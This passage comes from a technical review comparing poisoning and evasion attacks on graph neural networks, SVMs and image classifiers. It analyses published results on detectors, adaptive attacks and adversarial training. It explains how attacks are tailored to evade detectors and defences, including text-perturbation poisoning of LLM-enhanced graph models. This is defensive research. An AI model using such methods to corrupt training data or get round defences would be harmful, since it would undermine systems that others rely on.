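| PGD that redraws flagged edges, GOOD-AT | 82.6 | 79.4 | 76.5 |
| PGD with the penalty, GOOD-AT | 82.9 | 80.5 | 78.6 |

The redrawn edges all escape the detectors, so in the third row GOOD-AT is in effect a plain GCN. The attack that took a plain GCN down to 66.4% now leaves it at 76.5%. Li and colleagues call the hidden edges ineffective, which overstates the case, because they still cost almost nine points, nearly half the damage of the ordinary attack. (Another table in the paper gives 76.8% for ordinary PGD against 20 detectors with the same budget, without explaining the difference from 81.6%. On that figure, hiding the edges would gain the attacker almost nothing against GOOD-AT.)

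This result and the one for the evenly spread MetaAttack are the main evidence for their trade-off between an attack's strength and its detectability, which they state for an ideal detector. Some loss of strength is certain, since the best attack under an extra constraint can't beat the best attack without it. A loss larger than other constraints impose would support the hypothesis, and Li and colleagues offer such a comparison. They tested poisoning attacks that other researchers had tailored to seven existing defences, and scored each model by the area between its accuracy curve and the accuracy of a model that ignores the graph. On this scale 0 means no better than ignoring the graph, and an undamaged GCN on Cora would score 0.61. For six of the seven defences, evading the defence evidently weakened the attack very little, since the tailored attacks left a plain GCN with scores of 0.11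 to 0.20, about the same as the 0.15 left by an attack designed for the GCN itself.

So hiding from GOOD-AT is harder than hiding from most earlier defences. But the hypothesis is hard to refute because it refers to an "ideal" detector. If an attacker finds an easy way around some detector, one can always say that the detector wasn't ideal. The case for poisoning also has a gap. Self-training scored 0.45 to 0.47 against all of these attacks, but nobody had designed any of them to defeat it. Li and colleagues accept that an attacker could get around it by spreading the changes, but say that this ruins the attack. However, they tested the evenly spread MetaAttack only on a plain GCN, which still lost almost 17 points at a 20% budget.

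### An experiment that would decide the matter

A decisive test would vary the corruption of training nodes and test nodes separately. One could draw four random sets of nodes from the same graph and run MetaAttack against two of them, one at a time, leaving the other two alone. Each attack would treat its target set as the training set and use one-way edges so that only that set's neighbourhoods change. One model would then train on an attacked set and another on an untouched set, and both would be tested on the remaining two sets, one attacked and one untouched.

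If corrupted training nodes cause the errors, the model trained on attacked nodes should do worse on both test sets. If the mismatch causes them, that model should do worse on the untouched test nodes but better on the attacked ones, because their neighbourhoods resemble those it was trained on. To show what each pattern would look like, the table gives the accuracy of an ideal classifier on the two-class graph, with the same settings as before (h = 0.8, k = 4, one feature).

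| Training nodes | Test nodes | 2 new neighbours per attacked node | 4 new neighbours per attacked node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | Untouched | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| Attacked | Untouched | 77.6 | 22.4 |
| Untouched | Attacked | 60.4 | 46.0 |
| Attacked | Attacked | 60.4 | 54.0 |

With two new neighbours, matching the training nodes to the test nodes does not help, even though the divergence is 0.169. With four new neighbours, the boundary has reversed, and matching helps on both test sets. A real GCN might show either pattern, or the uniform loss caused by a small and noisy training set.

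The experiment should also measure the shift. Cora's 35 or so training nodes per class are far too few to estimate a divergence over all the features. It would be more practical to measure the size and sign of each class's movement along the directions that a clean model uses to separate it from the others. Li and colleagues' experiment with one-way edges already compares two test conditions for an attacked training set, and Zhan and Pei's experiment with the validation nodes compares two training sets on the same test nodes. In both experiments, the test nodes received far fewer adversarial edges than the training nodes.

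## Is poisoning stronger than evasion for graph models?

Researchers who study graph attacks often consider poisoning more dangerous than evasion, and Li and colleagues argue for this view. In the transductive setting, a poisoner can edit the edges of test nodes just as an evasion attacker can. The poisoner could therefore take any changes that work against a trained model and make them before training. Most of these changes would be around test nodes, so the model would learn from nearly clean neighbourhoods and then predict from corrupted ones, as it does under evasion. Li and colleagues conclude that poisoning can fully replicate evasion, and that evasion is unlikely to do more harm.

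Their own results on Cora contradict the argument. They ran two versions of PGD with a 10% budget, one with a loss on the training nodes and one on the unlabelled nodes. They scored each attack against a GCN trained on the clean graph (evasion) and one trained on the altered graph (poisoning). The table gives the accuracy, which is 83.56% without an attack.

| Nodes in PGD's loss | Evasion | Poisoning |
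|---|---|---|
| Training nodes | 83.39 | 77.92 |
| Unlabelled nodes | 81.94 | 83.55 |

When used for evasion, the version aimed at unlabelled nodes lowers the model's accuracy by 1.6 points, or about 32 of the 1,988 test nodes. This drop disappears when the model trains on the altered graph, so the same attack would fail as poisoning. The effect is small, but other experiments show a similar pattern. Xu and colleagues found that PGD with cross-entropy lowered a frozen GCN's accuracy on Cora by almost ten points, while Yoon and colleagues found that it did no harm to a retrained GCN.

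### Why retraining can undo an attack

Training produces weights θ(G) on the clean graph and θ(Ĝ) on the altered graph. The loss under evasion is L(f(Ĝ; θ(G))), and the loss when the same changes are used for poisoning is L(f(Ĝ; θ(Ĝ))). The copying argument treats these losses as equal, but under poisoning the model is trained after the attack and can adapt to it.

Suppose that training minimised exactly the loss that the attacker wants to raise. The old weights θ(G) would still be available to the victim, so the new ones could only be as good or better on the altered graph:

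L(f(Ĝ; θ(Ĝ))) ≤ L(f(Ĝ; θ(G))) for every Ĝ.

If training minimised the loss on the test nodes, the best poisoning attack could never beat the best evasion attack with the same budget. Real training minimises the loss on the labelled nodes, so any advantage of poisoning has to come from the difference between these two losses. When only a few nodes are labelled, they can badly mislead the model about the rest of the graph, but a large number of labelled nodes usually can't unless the attacker has a very large budget.

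An exact copy requires that the changes do not affect the training nodes' predictions and that training starts from the same random weights. The edge 2–4 in the four-node graph meets the first condition. It joins two test nodes, leaves the weight at 1 and raises the loss by 0.68 in both settings. On Cora, about a quarter of the changes that PGD makes with the loss on unlabelled nodes have a training node at one end or both. If every node has four neighbours and 10% of the nodes are labelled, 57% of the remaining changes have at least one end next to a training node (1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57), which is close enough to affect that node's prediction in a two-layer GCN. Under these assumptions, only about a third of all the changes leave training unaffected.

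Most of these side effects are weak, so the random starting weights may matter more. Many different sets of weights fit the labelled nodes about equally well, and an attack tuned to one set can fail against another. Suppose a test node has one neighbour, their features average to (0.5, 0.5), and a positive score means the right class. Model A has weights (0.4, 1.6) and model B has (1.6, 0.4), perhaps because they started from different random values.

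| Inserted neighbour | New average | Score under A | Score under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (0.5, −1.6) | (0.50, −0.20) | −0.12 | 0.72 |
| (−1.1, −1.1) | (−0.03, −0.03) | −0.07 | −0.07 |

An attacker who optimises against A picks the first neighbour, because it lowers A's score the most. If retraining produces B, that model classifies the node correctly. The second neighbour lowers A's score slightly less but makes both models misclassify the node.

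Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, found this dependence in practice. They used PGD to find edge changes that attacked a trained model, then reused those changes as poisoning. The changes did more harm when the victim trained from the same random seed as the attacker's model. The effect was strongest for ProGNN, a defence that learns a cleaned-up graph together with the weights. Against ProGNN, the reused changes worked only when the seeds matched. The researchers removed much of this dependence by training several models from different seeds and having each PGD step attack one of them at random, which favours changes like the second neighbour in the example.

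Li and colleagues say their evasion attack is weak partly because it uses some of its budget on misclassified nodes. They expect the edges changed this way to do more harm in poisoning, but those edges did less harm after retraining than before.

The choice of loss seems to affect how well an attack survives retraining. In Yoon and colleagues' comparison, PGD with the margin loss harmed a retrained GCN on Cora, but PGD with cross-entropy did not. Mujkanovic and colleagues used margin losses for most of their attacks and call the copied attacks "surprisingly strong". Copying beat MetaAttack when MetaAttack's surrogate trained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes. When the surrogate used plain gradient descent, attacks that use the meta-gradient almost always did better than copies. So a poisoner can often reuse an evasion attack, but it loses some strength and may do no damage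 after retraining.

Copying should work best against a single node. Changing a few edges around one test node barely alters the training data, so only the random initialization changes the weights much. To poison single nodes, Mujkanovic and colleagues used only this method, which they describe as common practice.

### Poisoning edges against a frozen model

The reverse transfer also fails. PGD with the loss on training nodes lowers accuracy by 5.6 points for a retrained GCN and by 0.2 points for a frozen one. About 390 of the edges it changes join a training node to a node outside the training set, so up to a sixth of those other nodes gain or lose a neighbour. But PGD selected these edges for their effect on the training nodes, and they evidently barely affect the other nodes.

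MetaAttack has the same weakness when few nodes are labelled. Li and colleagues cite experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which it failed as an evasion attack with 10% training nodes. They attribute the failure to where its edges lie. With a 10% budget on Cora, only 3 of its 505 changes join two nodes outside the training set, so most test neighbourhoods stay clean. Changing the former training data no longer affects a frozen model, and its predictions stay the same for test nodes that the attack hasn't reached.

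MetaAttack's edge scores are also wrong for evasion, because they include the effect through training, which can't occur once training is over. In the four-node graph, for example, the edge 1–3 gets its whole score from that effect. MetaAttack can still damage a frozen model, though, and in Xu and colleagues' tests on Cora it did almost half as much damage as PGD. MetaAttack should become a better evasion attack when most nodes are labelled, because it then moves its edges to the test nodes, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

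Geisler and colleagues designed PR-BCD (also written PRBCD) for evasion. It works like PGD, but on a random block of node pairs at a time. After each gradient step and projection, it keeps the pairs with high values and replaces the others with new random pairs. Li and colleagues found that on Citeseer, with 10% of nodes used for training, none of PR-BCD's changes were between two training nodes at any budget from 5% to 20%, and only 8 to 10% were between a training node and another node.

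With a 5% budget, 183 random changes would touch a training node about 35 times, while PR-BCD's 183 changes do so only 15 times. A likely reason is that an edge between two test nodes can cause errors at both ends, while the training node at the end of a mixed edge doesn't count towards the attacker's goal. Li and colleagues accordingly advise evasion attackers to leave training nodes alone. (They also advise against the loss on unlabelled nodes unless the attack uses meta-gradients. For evasion, this contradicts their own PGD results, and they may have meant the loss on training nodes.)

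### Damage at similar budgets

A fair comparison would test the strongest poisoning and evasion attacks on the same model with the same budget. PGD with cross-entropy is a weak evasion attack, so the results at the start of this section don't show whether poisoning or evasion is more dangerous, though they are enough to refute the copying argument.

Results from different papers allow a rough comparison on Cora. With 140 labelled nodes and a 5% budget, MetaAttack lowered a retrained GCN's accuracy by 17.4 points in Li and colleagues' experiments, and PGD lowered a frozen GCN's accuracy by 9.8 points in Xu and colleagues'. With a 15% budget and 10% training nodes, MetaAttack left a retrained GCN at 66.4%. The same group's 2024 work on edges as outliers reports the same accuracy for a frozen GCN under PGD, though its data split and clean accuracy may differ somewhat. Poisoning therefore did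 clearly more damage in the comparison with very few labels, and little or no more in the other, as one would expect if its advantage comes from labelled nodes that misrepresent the rest.

The evasion figures also come from attacks that others have since improved. EvA, the evolutionary search, does much more damage than PR-BCD on several graphs, but would need far more computation if used for poisoning. The published figures may therefore understate the damage the strongest possible attack could do in both settings, by unknown amounts.

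### Memorising the clean graph

Transductive evasion tests have a problem of their own. The defender trains on a clean graph that already contains every test node, and the only thing that changes afterwards is what the attacker changes. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, point out that a defender could simply store the clean graph. Given any GNN f, they define a second model f̃ that discards whatever graph it receives and uses the stored one:

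f̃(Ĝ) = f(G) for every altered graph Ĝ.

The error of f̃ under attack equals the clean error of f, so f̃ is perfectly robust with no loss of accuracy. If f has the lowest possible clean error, no model can do better under attack. But f̃ has not learned to tell harmful edges from useful ones, and it would be useless on a graph that had really changed.

In *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021), Zheng, Zou and colleagues raised a similar objection about a competition in which attackers added fake nodes to a citation graph. The defenders had seen all the genuine test nodes during training, so they could memorise them and recognise the fakes by elimination.

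Gosch and colleagues showed that ordinary training can produce something close to f̃, even though f̃ is not a serious defence. They examined adversarial training for graphs, which attacks the current model at every step and then trains it on the altered graph. Earlier work had combined this with self-training on predicted labels, and most of the reported robustness came from the self-training. Adversarial training alone sometimes made a GCN less robust. The predicted labels come from a model that saw the clean graph, so training on them gives the final model information about the clean test nodes.

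A more flexible network exposed the problem fully. GPRGNN first processes each node's own features with an ordinary neural network and then mixes the results over the graph:

output = softmax(Σₖ γₖ Aᵏ H), with k running from 0 to K.

Here H contains the processed features, A is the normalised adjacency matrix, and the trainable number γₖ sets the influence of nodes k steps away. If every γₖ except γ₀ is zero, the model does not use the edges. After adversarial training with a very large budget, GPRGNN's accuracy on Cora stayed almost constant however many edges the attacker changed. The model had in effect memorised the predicted label for each node's features.

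A plain GCN trained only on the true labels has no such memory, so the objection hardly affects the 81.94% that Li and colleagues measured. But it does affect any claim that a defended model withstands evasion better than poisoning, because a poisoner changes the graph before the defender sees it, leaving no clean version to memorise.

### What inductive tests change

In an inductive test, new nodes arrive after training, so the defender has no stored copy of their edges. The defender can still compare the training graph with its stored copy, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues note that this makes a change between two training nodes easy to reverse. Their attack therefore only makes changes that can't be undone this way.

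The copying argument doesn't apply in this setting. An evasion attack consists mainly of changes to the test nodes' edges, and someone who poisons the training graph before those nodes exist can't make such changes. The argument therefore depends on the transductive setting, which is also where evasion tests are least trustworthy.

Gosch and colleagues repeated the evaluation inductively. They used 20 labelled nodes per class for training, 20 per class for validation and 10% of all nodes for testing, and set the attack budget as a percentage of half the sum of the test nodes' degrees. The table shows accuracy under PR-BCD, which attacks each model directly. The GPRGNN had been adversarially trained with the same kind of attack.

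| Graph | GCN, clean | GCN, 10% | GCN, 25% | GPRGNN, clean | GPRGNN, 10% | GPRGNN, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.9 | 59.1 | 44.1 | 79.9 | 71.9 | 66.3 |
| Cora-ML | 82.5 | 57.4 | 38.0 | 82.5 | 73.5 | 69.0 |
| Citeseer | 72.0 | 51.7 | 38.0 | 72.6 | 67.6 | 64.3 |
| Pubmed | 77.4 | 54.0 | 39.3 | 80.4 | 73.0 | 68.8 |

The undefended GCN loses 20 to 25 points with a 10% budget. Evasion is therefore a serious threat when the attack suits the setting, even though a frozen GCN lost only 1.6 points in Li and colleagues' test. Adversarial training now helps a great deal, and memorising known test nodes can't explain the gain.

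Part of the damage may not be genuine error. PR-BCD limits the total number of changes but not the number at any one node, and Gosch and colleagues found that it often changed more edges at a node than the node originally had. The synthetic graphs in an earlier section showed that so many changes can alter which class is the most probable. Gosch and colleagues therefore designed a variant, LR-BCD, that may change at most half of a node's edges, rounded down, so it can't change the edges of a node with a single neighbour.

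With a 10% budget on Cora-ML, PR-BCD lowers the GCN's accuracy to 57.4%. LR-BCD, which also limits how much each node's neighbourhood can change, lowers it to 59.2%, so it does over 90% as much damage. With a 25% budget, accuracy falls to 38.0% under PR-BCD and 48.5% under LR-BCD.

The per-node limit also affects what a model learns from adversarial training. On a small social network, GPRGNN learned to ignore almost all of the graph's structure when it was trained against attacks without this limit. When the attacks had the limit, it became robust and still used the edges.

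### Attacks on defences in both settings

A defence can look strong because its designers tested it in only one setting, or against attacks that weren't adapted to it. Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 defences for graph models and picked seven popular ones that cover the main strategies. Among these, SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified, low-rank version, and GRAND trains on many copies of the graph with some features randomly removed. The original evaluations had tested Jaccard pruning only against evasion, and GNNGuard, SVD-GCN and GRAND only against poisoning.

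Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked all seven defences through both poisoning and evasion, using adaptive attacks, which use full knowledge of the defence. They tested on Citeseer and a graph they call Cora-ML, whose 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges match the component called Cora in other papers. Attacks on the whole test set could change up to 15% of the graph's edges, and attacks on a single node could make up to twice as many changes as the node had edges. For evasion they relied mainly on PGD, and for poisoning on attacks copied from evasion, MetaAttack and a new attack called Meta-PGD.

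Meta-PGD combines the two main methods, PGD and MetaAttack. Like PGD, it gives every node pair a value between 0 and 1, but in each round it trains a model on the partly altered graph and differentiates through that training. It can lower a pair's value again in a later round, whereas MetaAttack can't undo an edge flip. Meta-PGD was slightly stronger than MetaAttack overall, though not against every defence.

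Adapting an attack usually meant finding the step in the defence that blocked the gradient and replacing it during the search. GNNGuard, for example, sets the influence of edges between dissimilar nodes to zero, so the gradient for those edges vanishes. The attack computes gradients without this cut-off, then tests the chosen edges against the full defence. A first working attack took about half an hour to develop for Jaccard pruning and three days for SVD-GCN.

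Measured robustness was 40% lower on average under the adaptive attacks than under attacks designed for a plain GCN. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN tuned with the same care. SVD-GCN's accuracy fell to 24% and 9% in the two settings, even under small attack budgets. GRAND and the Soft Median kept some of their advantage, but less than their designers had reported.

The best type of attack still depended on the setting. PGD was almost always strongest for evasion, where the meta-gradient attacks did badly. For poisoning, MetaAttack or Meta-PGD was strongest. The split that Li and colleagues found for a plain GCN also holds for models with very different defences.

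These experiments don't show whether poisoning is stronger than evasion, however, because the main comparison of accuracies uses a 5% budget for evasion and 2.5% for poisoning. Poisoning also takes more computation, since the attacker has to differentiate through the whole training of each defence. For ProGNN and GRAND, this was possible only after the training was simplified. On ogbn-arxiv, Mujkanovic and colleagues poisoned the graph by copying changes that PR-BCD had found for evasion, and a poisoner may have few better options on large graphs.

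Adversarial training protects against evasion by preparing the model for changes to a clean graph. Under poisoning, the defender has only the altered graph, so they would train the model to be stable around that graph instead. Mujkanovic and colleagues warn that this could even reinforce the attack, and they left such defences out of their study.

### Graph models with language-model features

Most of these experiments represent documents as simple word lists. Newer systems often use a language model to turn each node's text into a vector, which a GNN combines with the vectors of neighbouring nodes. Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, tested 24 such systems, pairing eight ways of producing node features with three types of GNN. They used six attacks on edges and three on text, which altered characters, words or sentences.

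The systems lost a much smaller share of their accuracy than GNNs with simple text features, especially when the attacker changed many edges. The language models might have seen the test labels during training, since Cora and Pubmed are old and widely available, so Ma and colleagues included a citation graph released after many of these models. They found that leakage didn't systematically explain the gains. They attribute the robustness to features that carry more information about a node's class and its place in the graph. If a node's own text identifies its class well, a few misleading neighbours should matter less.

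The attacks on text also reuse evasion methods for poisoning. Ma and colleagues altered the text with methods designed to mislead an already trained language model, then trained the GNN on the resulting features. They didn't retrain the language models on the corrupted text, which would have taken a lot of computation. The same change is therefore an evasion attack on the language model and a poisoning attack on the GNN. Altering both text and edges did more harm than altering either alone.

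Ma and colleagues state that poisoning is more damaging than evasion, but they cite earlier work for this and ran no evasion attacks on the complete systems. Their attackers also knew nothing about the victim's design. The seven older defences had looked robust under similar conditions, but lost an average of 40% of their measured robustness once attackers took the defence into account.

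## How poisoning succeeds on learners without graphs

When an attacker poisons a graph, the altered edges affect both the model's training and its input at test time. With most other learners, poisoning changes only the training data. For example, poisoning a spam filter's training set doesn't change the incoming messages, so all the harm comes through the learned parameters. Any such attack makes the training data differ from the test data, so the distribution account is true almost by definition. It explains the damage only if the size or kind of difference predicts it.

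### One point against a support vector machine

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked a classifier that assigns classes by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b. A support vector machine (SVM) learns w and b by keeping the weights small while minimising the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), where the label y is +1 or −1. The loss counts only points that lie on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The learned weights are

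w = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, with 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C,

where αᵢ is zero for points safely on the right side, and the constant C caps the coefficient of any one point.

The attacker adds a point to the training data and improves its position step by step:

1. Copy an example of one class and give it the label of the other.
2. Train the SVM with this point included.
3. Differentiate the hinge loss on a separate validation set with respect to the position of the added point, and move the point slightly in the direction that raises the loss.
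4. Repeat the last two steps until the loss stops rising.

The derivative has to include how the trained SVM responds when the poisoning point moves. MetaAttack gets the corresponding derivative by backpropagating through 100 training steps. Biggio and colleagues instead use the fact that points exactly on the trained SVM's margin satisfy y·f(x) = 1. These equations must still hold after the poisoning point moves slightly, so differentiating them gives the change in every αᵢ and in b. The result holds only while the same points stay on the margin, which is why the attack takes small steps.

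With 100 handwritten digits from MNIST as training data, adding a single optimised point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20% in the runs shown. Each run began with an ordinary mislabelled digit, which did much less harm than the optimised one. In repeated runs with more poisoned points, the damage grew steadily, though it varied a great deal from run to run.

By number of points, one in 101 is a very small change to the training distribution. It can still do harm because the point contributes αᵢxᵢ to the weights w. The coefficient αᵢ is capped, but the contribution grows with the size of the point's features. In a two-dimensional test with a linear SVM, the attack moved its point to the corner of the permitted region, because the error would have kept rising beyond it. Averaging over neighbours on a graph has the same weakness.

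These conditions favour the attacker, who knows the training data and chooses the label of the added point. Biggio and colleagues note that a spammer can send any message but can't decide how recipients label it.

### Evasion and poisoning in one framework

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis et al., 2018) treats evasion and poisoning as one problem, in which the attacker uses PGD to move a point so that a loss rises. For an edge in a graph, the gradient can have one term for the edge's direct effect on the loss and another for its effect through training. Without a graph, evasion has only the direct term, because the weights are fixed. Poisoning a model that consists of a weight vector has only the training term, because the poison point isn't used to classify the test data.

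They then asked when an attack computed on a surrogate also works on a different target model. For a small change of length ε, a straight-line approximation gives

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε × S × R.

S is the length of the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input. R is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. If S = 2 and ε = 0.5, an attacker who knows the target raises the loss by 1, and one whose surrogate has R = 0.6 raises it by 0.6. For poisoning, the same formula applies to the loss on validation data as a function of the poison point. V is the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given point across surrogates trained on different samples of data. If V is large, the attacker may optimize toward a peak in the loss that exists only for one sample.

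Demontis and colleagues compared weakly and strongly regularised versions of several learners, including SVMs, logistic regression and neural networks. They tested evasion on handwritten eights and nines and on a collection of Android apps. They tested poisoning on the same digits and on a set of faces, with up to 20% poison in the training data.

| Measure | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient size S of the target | Larger gradients go with more damage | The same |
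| Alignment R | Better alignment goes with better transfer | The same, and the best guide to a good surrogate |
| Variability V of the surrogate's loss | Lower variability goes with better transfer | Little effect, and higher variability even helped SVM surrogates |

The link between gradient size and vulnerability holds only within one type of learner, so an SVM with large gradients needn't be more vulnerable than a network with small ones. On the digits, the weakly regularised target was significantly more vulnerable to both poisoning and evasion for every learner tested. On the faces, where the training sets had only 300 images, this held for three of four learners at the lower poisoning level reported. The choice between weakly and strongly regularised surrogates made no significant difference there.

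A strongly regularised surrogate is usually better for evasion because its loss is smoother. For poisoning, the best surrogate is generally regularised about as strongly as the target. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the poisoning loss varying little between samples for most classifiers, which makes alignment matter more.

S and R track the damage, as expected, since their product is the damage to first order. It is more informative that regularisation, which a defender controls, reduces both vulnerabilities at once. All three measures describe how sensitive a model is to a change, much as the linear account of Goodfellow and his co-authors does for images. None of them involves a distance between training and test data.

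The surrogate problem is also easier here than on graphs, because a linear SVM or a logistic regression has essentially one best solution for a given training set. The graph attacks that Mujkanovic and colleagues copied from evasion had to survive retraining from new random weights as well. In the digit experiments, random forests withstood most poison, and so did neural networks when the poison came from strongly regularised linear surrogates. Demontis and colleagues suggest that such large models can fit a few odd points without changing their predictions elsewhere.

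### Datasets that resist poisoning

In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that the damage from poisoning depended more on the dataset than on the attack. They ran four leading attacks on linear models, adding poison equal to 3% of the training data. The attacks mostly did similar damage on any one dataset, but the damage differed by more than a factor of ten between datasets.

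To find out why, Suya and colleagues worked out the best possible attack on a very simple learner. Its data come from two equally common classes, each normally distributed on a line. Training sets the position of the boundary and which side is positive, but the size of the weight is fixed. The attacker can add a share ε of poisoned points anywhere between −u and u. They proved that the best attack puts all of these points at the two ends of the range, with positive labels at −u and negative labels at u.

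The attack then does one of two things. It moves the boundary a little, or it makes the classifier swap the two classes. For classes centred on −γ and γ, their condition for a swap simplifies to

ε(1 + u) ≥ L₋ − L₊,

where L₊ is the hinge loss of the correct classifier on clean data and L₋ is that of the reversed one. The left side is the loss on the poison that the learner avoids by reversing. The table works this out for ε = 3% and a standard deviation of 1 in each class.

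| Class means | Clean error (%) | Error if the boundary only moves (%) | Reach u needed for a swap | Error after the swap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 15.87 | 15.93 | 53 | 84.1 |
| −3 and 3 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 132 | 99.9 |

Poison makes up 2.9% of the final training data in every case. With the closer classes, it does almost nothing at a reach of 52 but reverses the classifier at 53. Under the symmetric attack on a two-class graph, accuracy likewise did not fall up to a threshold and collapsed beyond it. The share of altered data is therefore a weak predictor of the damage unless one also knows how far the attacker can move that data and how far apart the classes are.

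For data with many features, Suya and colleagues measure everything along the weight vector of the clean model. Separation is the distance between the two class means in that direction, spread is the standard deviation within the classes, and size is the length of the range that poison points may occupy. They prove that

error after the best attack ≤ clean loss + ε·ℓ(size),

where ℓ(size) is 1 + size for the hinge loss. The proof is short. Every misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the error can't exceed the loss. The victim minimises the total loss on clean and poisoned data, so this total can't exceed what the clean model would incur on the same data. And a poison point costs the clean model at most 1 + size. Well-separated classes with little spread make the clean loss small, and a small permitted set limits the rest.

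The next table gives their results for a linear SVM. Adult contains census records, Dogfish contains photographs of dogs and fish, and Enron contains emails that the model classifies as spam or legitimate.

| Dataset | Clean error (%) | Rise in error (points) | Separation / spread | Separation / size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
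| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The attacks do much less damage to classifiers that distinguish ones from sevens than to those trained on Enron emails, and the two ratios differ between the datasets as the theory would suggest. Clean error is a poor guide to how vulnerable a classifier is to poisoning. Removing the 3% of Enron emails nearest the decision boundary cut clean error to 0.2%, yet poisoning still raised the error by 33.1 percentage points.

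The evidence is weaker on which ratio matters. Suya and colleagues protected Enron with a filter that discards outlying points. The filter raised the ratio of separation to size from 0.01 to 0.11 and left the ratio of separation to spread at 1.18, but poisoning still raised the error by 25.6 points. Dogfish has a lower ratio of separation to size than the filtered Enron data, yet it suffers less than a third of the damage. Enron is therefore probably vulnerable mostly because its classes are poorly separated relative to their spread. The theory's normal distributions also fit these emails poorly, since two normal classes 1.18 standard deviations apart would give a clean error of about 28%.

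In another test, Suya and colleagues trained linear models to tell trucks from ships, using image features from progressively better networks. As the features improved, both ratios rose and the damage shrank, and each ratio had a correlation of −0.98 with the damage. Because the ratios rose together, this test doesn't separate their effects either. Suya and colleagues claim only a correlation, although they suspect that the factors cause the difference.

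The finding that ones and sevens resist poisoning seems to conflict with the 2012 attack, in which a single point among 100 digits did far more damage to a classifier for the same pair. Suya and colleagues fault earlier evaluations for, among other things, using heavily reduced versions of this dataset. A small training set makes poisoning easier here, as it does on Cora, even though there are no neighbourhoods to corrupt.

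### A few altered images or nearly all of them

Deep image classifiers are hard to poison with a few points, and much of the work on them since 2019 instead assumes that the attacker can slightly alter every training image but must keep the correct labels. The usual motive is to let a company or photographer publish pictures that people can view but nobody can use to train a model.

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, used an ordinary evasion attack to poison training data. They trained a network on clean data, froze it, and ran 250 steps of PGD on each training image to raise the frozen network's loss, changing no pixel by more than 8/255 of the brightness range. They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered images with their original labels. On CIFAR-10, this reduced accuracy on clean test images from 94.56% to 6.25%, below the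 10% expected from guessing. Random noise of the same size reduced it only to 90.52%. Five architectures trained on the poisoned images all ended between 6% and 11%, although the attack had used only one of them.

The effect almost disappears when the victim also has some clean images. The table compares training on the clean images alone with training on both the clean and altered images.

| Share of clean images | Clean images only (%) | Clean and altered images (%) |
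|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 6.25 |
| 10% | 82.30 | 85.34 |
| 20% | 87.90 | 88.23 |
| 50% | 92.48 | 92.20 |
| 80% | 93.90 | 93.65 |

When 5,000 of the 50,000 images are clean, accuracy recovers to 85%. The altered images are then nearly useless for training but do hardly any harm. An attacker who controls a fifth of the data can therefore lower accuracy by less than one point, about as much as deleting that fifth would. This attack works by withholding information, unlike the one on the SVM, where a single point spoiled what the model learned from the other 100.

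Altered training images do little harm when they are scattered across all the classes. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) altered every image of one class and none of the others. The network classified 2.7% of that class correctly and 94.7% of the rest, so overall accuracy fell 9 points to about 85.5%. When they used the same method to alter a random 20% of all images, accuracy was 94.0%, less than a point below normal. Averaged over the classes, as in Li and colleagues' measure for graphs, the scattered attack changes 20% of the training distribution and the concentrated one 10%. The smaller shift does far more damage because it leaves the network no clean examples of the class.

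### Features from the wrong class

Fowl and colleagues explain their result by the fragile predictive features that Ilyas and his co-authors described. If a picture of a dog is given such features of cats but keeps the label "dog", a network trained on such pictures learns to associate those features with dogs. At test time, it then classifies real cats as dogs.

Several results support this explanation. When every class had its own fixed target class, the victim confused the same pairs of classes as the network that Fowl and colleagues had attacked. Relabelling the altered images with the attacked network's predictions raised the victim's accuracy from 6.25% to 75.69%. Accuracy was far lower in a control that replaced the altered images with images of house numbers labelled by the same network, so the labels alone don't explain the gain.

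They also tested the victim model on its own training images with the alterations removed. It classified 99.99% of the altered images correctly, but only 6.16% of the clean originals. Both tests used the same pictures and labels, so removing the alterations alone accounts for the difference. This is much more direct evidence for a harmful mismatch than anything in the graph experiments, where attacks change training and test neighbourhoods together. But random noise also creates a mismatch, and it lowers accuracy by only four points.

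### Shifts of equal size and unequal harm

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, formalized the idea of a bounded shift as a theorem. They compare two datasets using the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which is at most ε if moving each example by no more than ε, without changing its label, can turn one distribution into the other. An attack that alters each image by at most ε stays within this limit.

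The theorem states that, for any classifier f,

error of f on the clean data ≤ worst-case error of f on the poisoned data,

where the worst case allows someone to move each poisoned example by up to ε again. The reason is that every clean image lies within ε of its poisoned version. A model that is right everywhere within that distance of the poisoned images is therefore right on the clean ones. Adversarial training minimises exactly this worst-case error, so it should defend against poisoning as well as evasion.

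The size of the shift limits the damage in this theorem but doesn't determine it. Tao and colleagues show this with an example of two normally distributed classes, in which one robust feature has class means of ±1 and many fragile features have class means of ±η. The attacker may move each fragile feature by 2η, either against its class, so that ±η becomes ∓η, or in favour of its class, so that ±η becomes ±3η. They prove that both changes raise the error and that the change against the class always raises it more.

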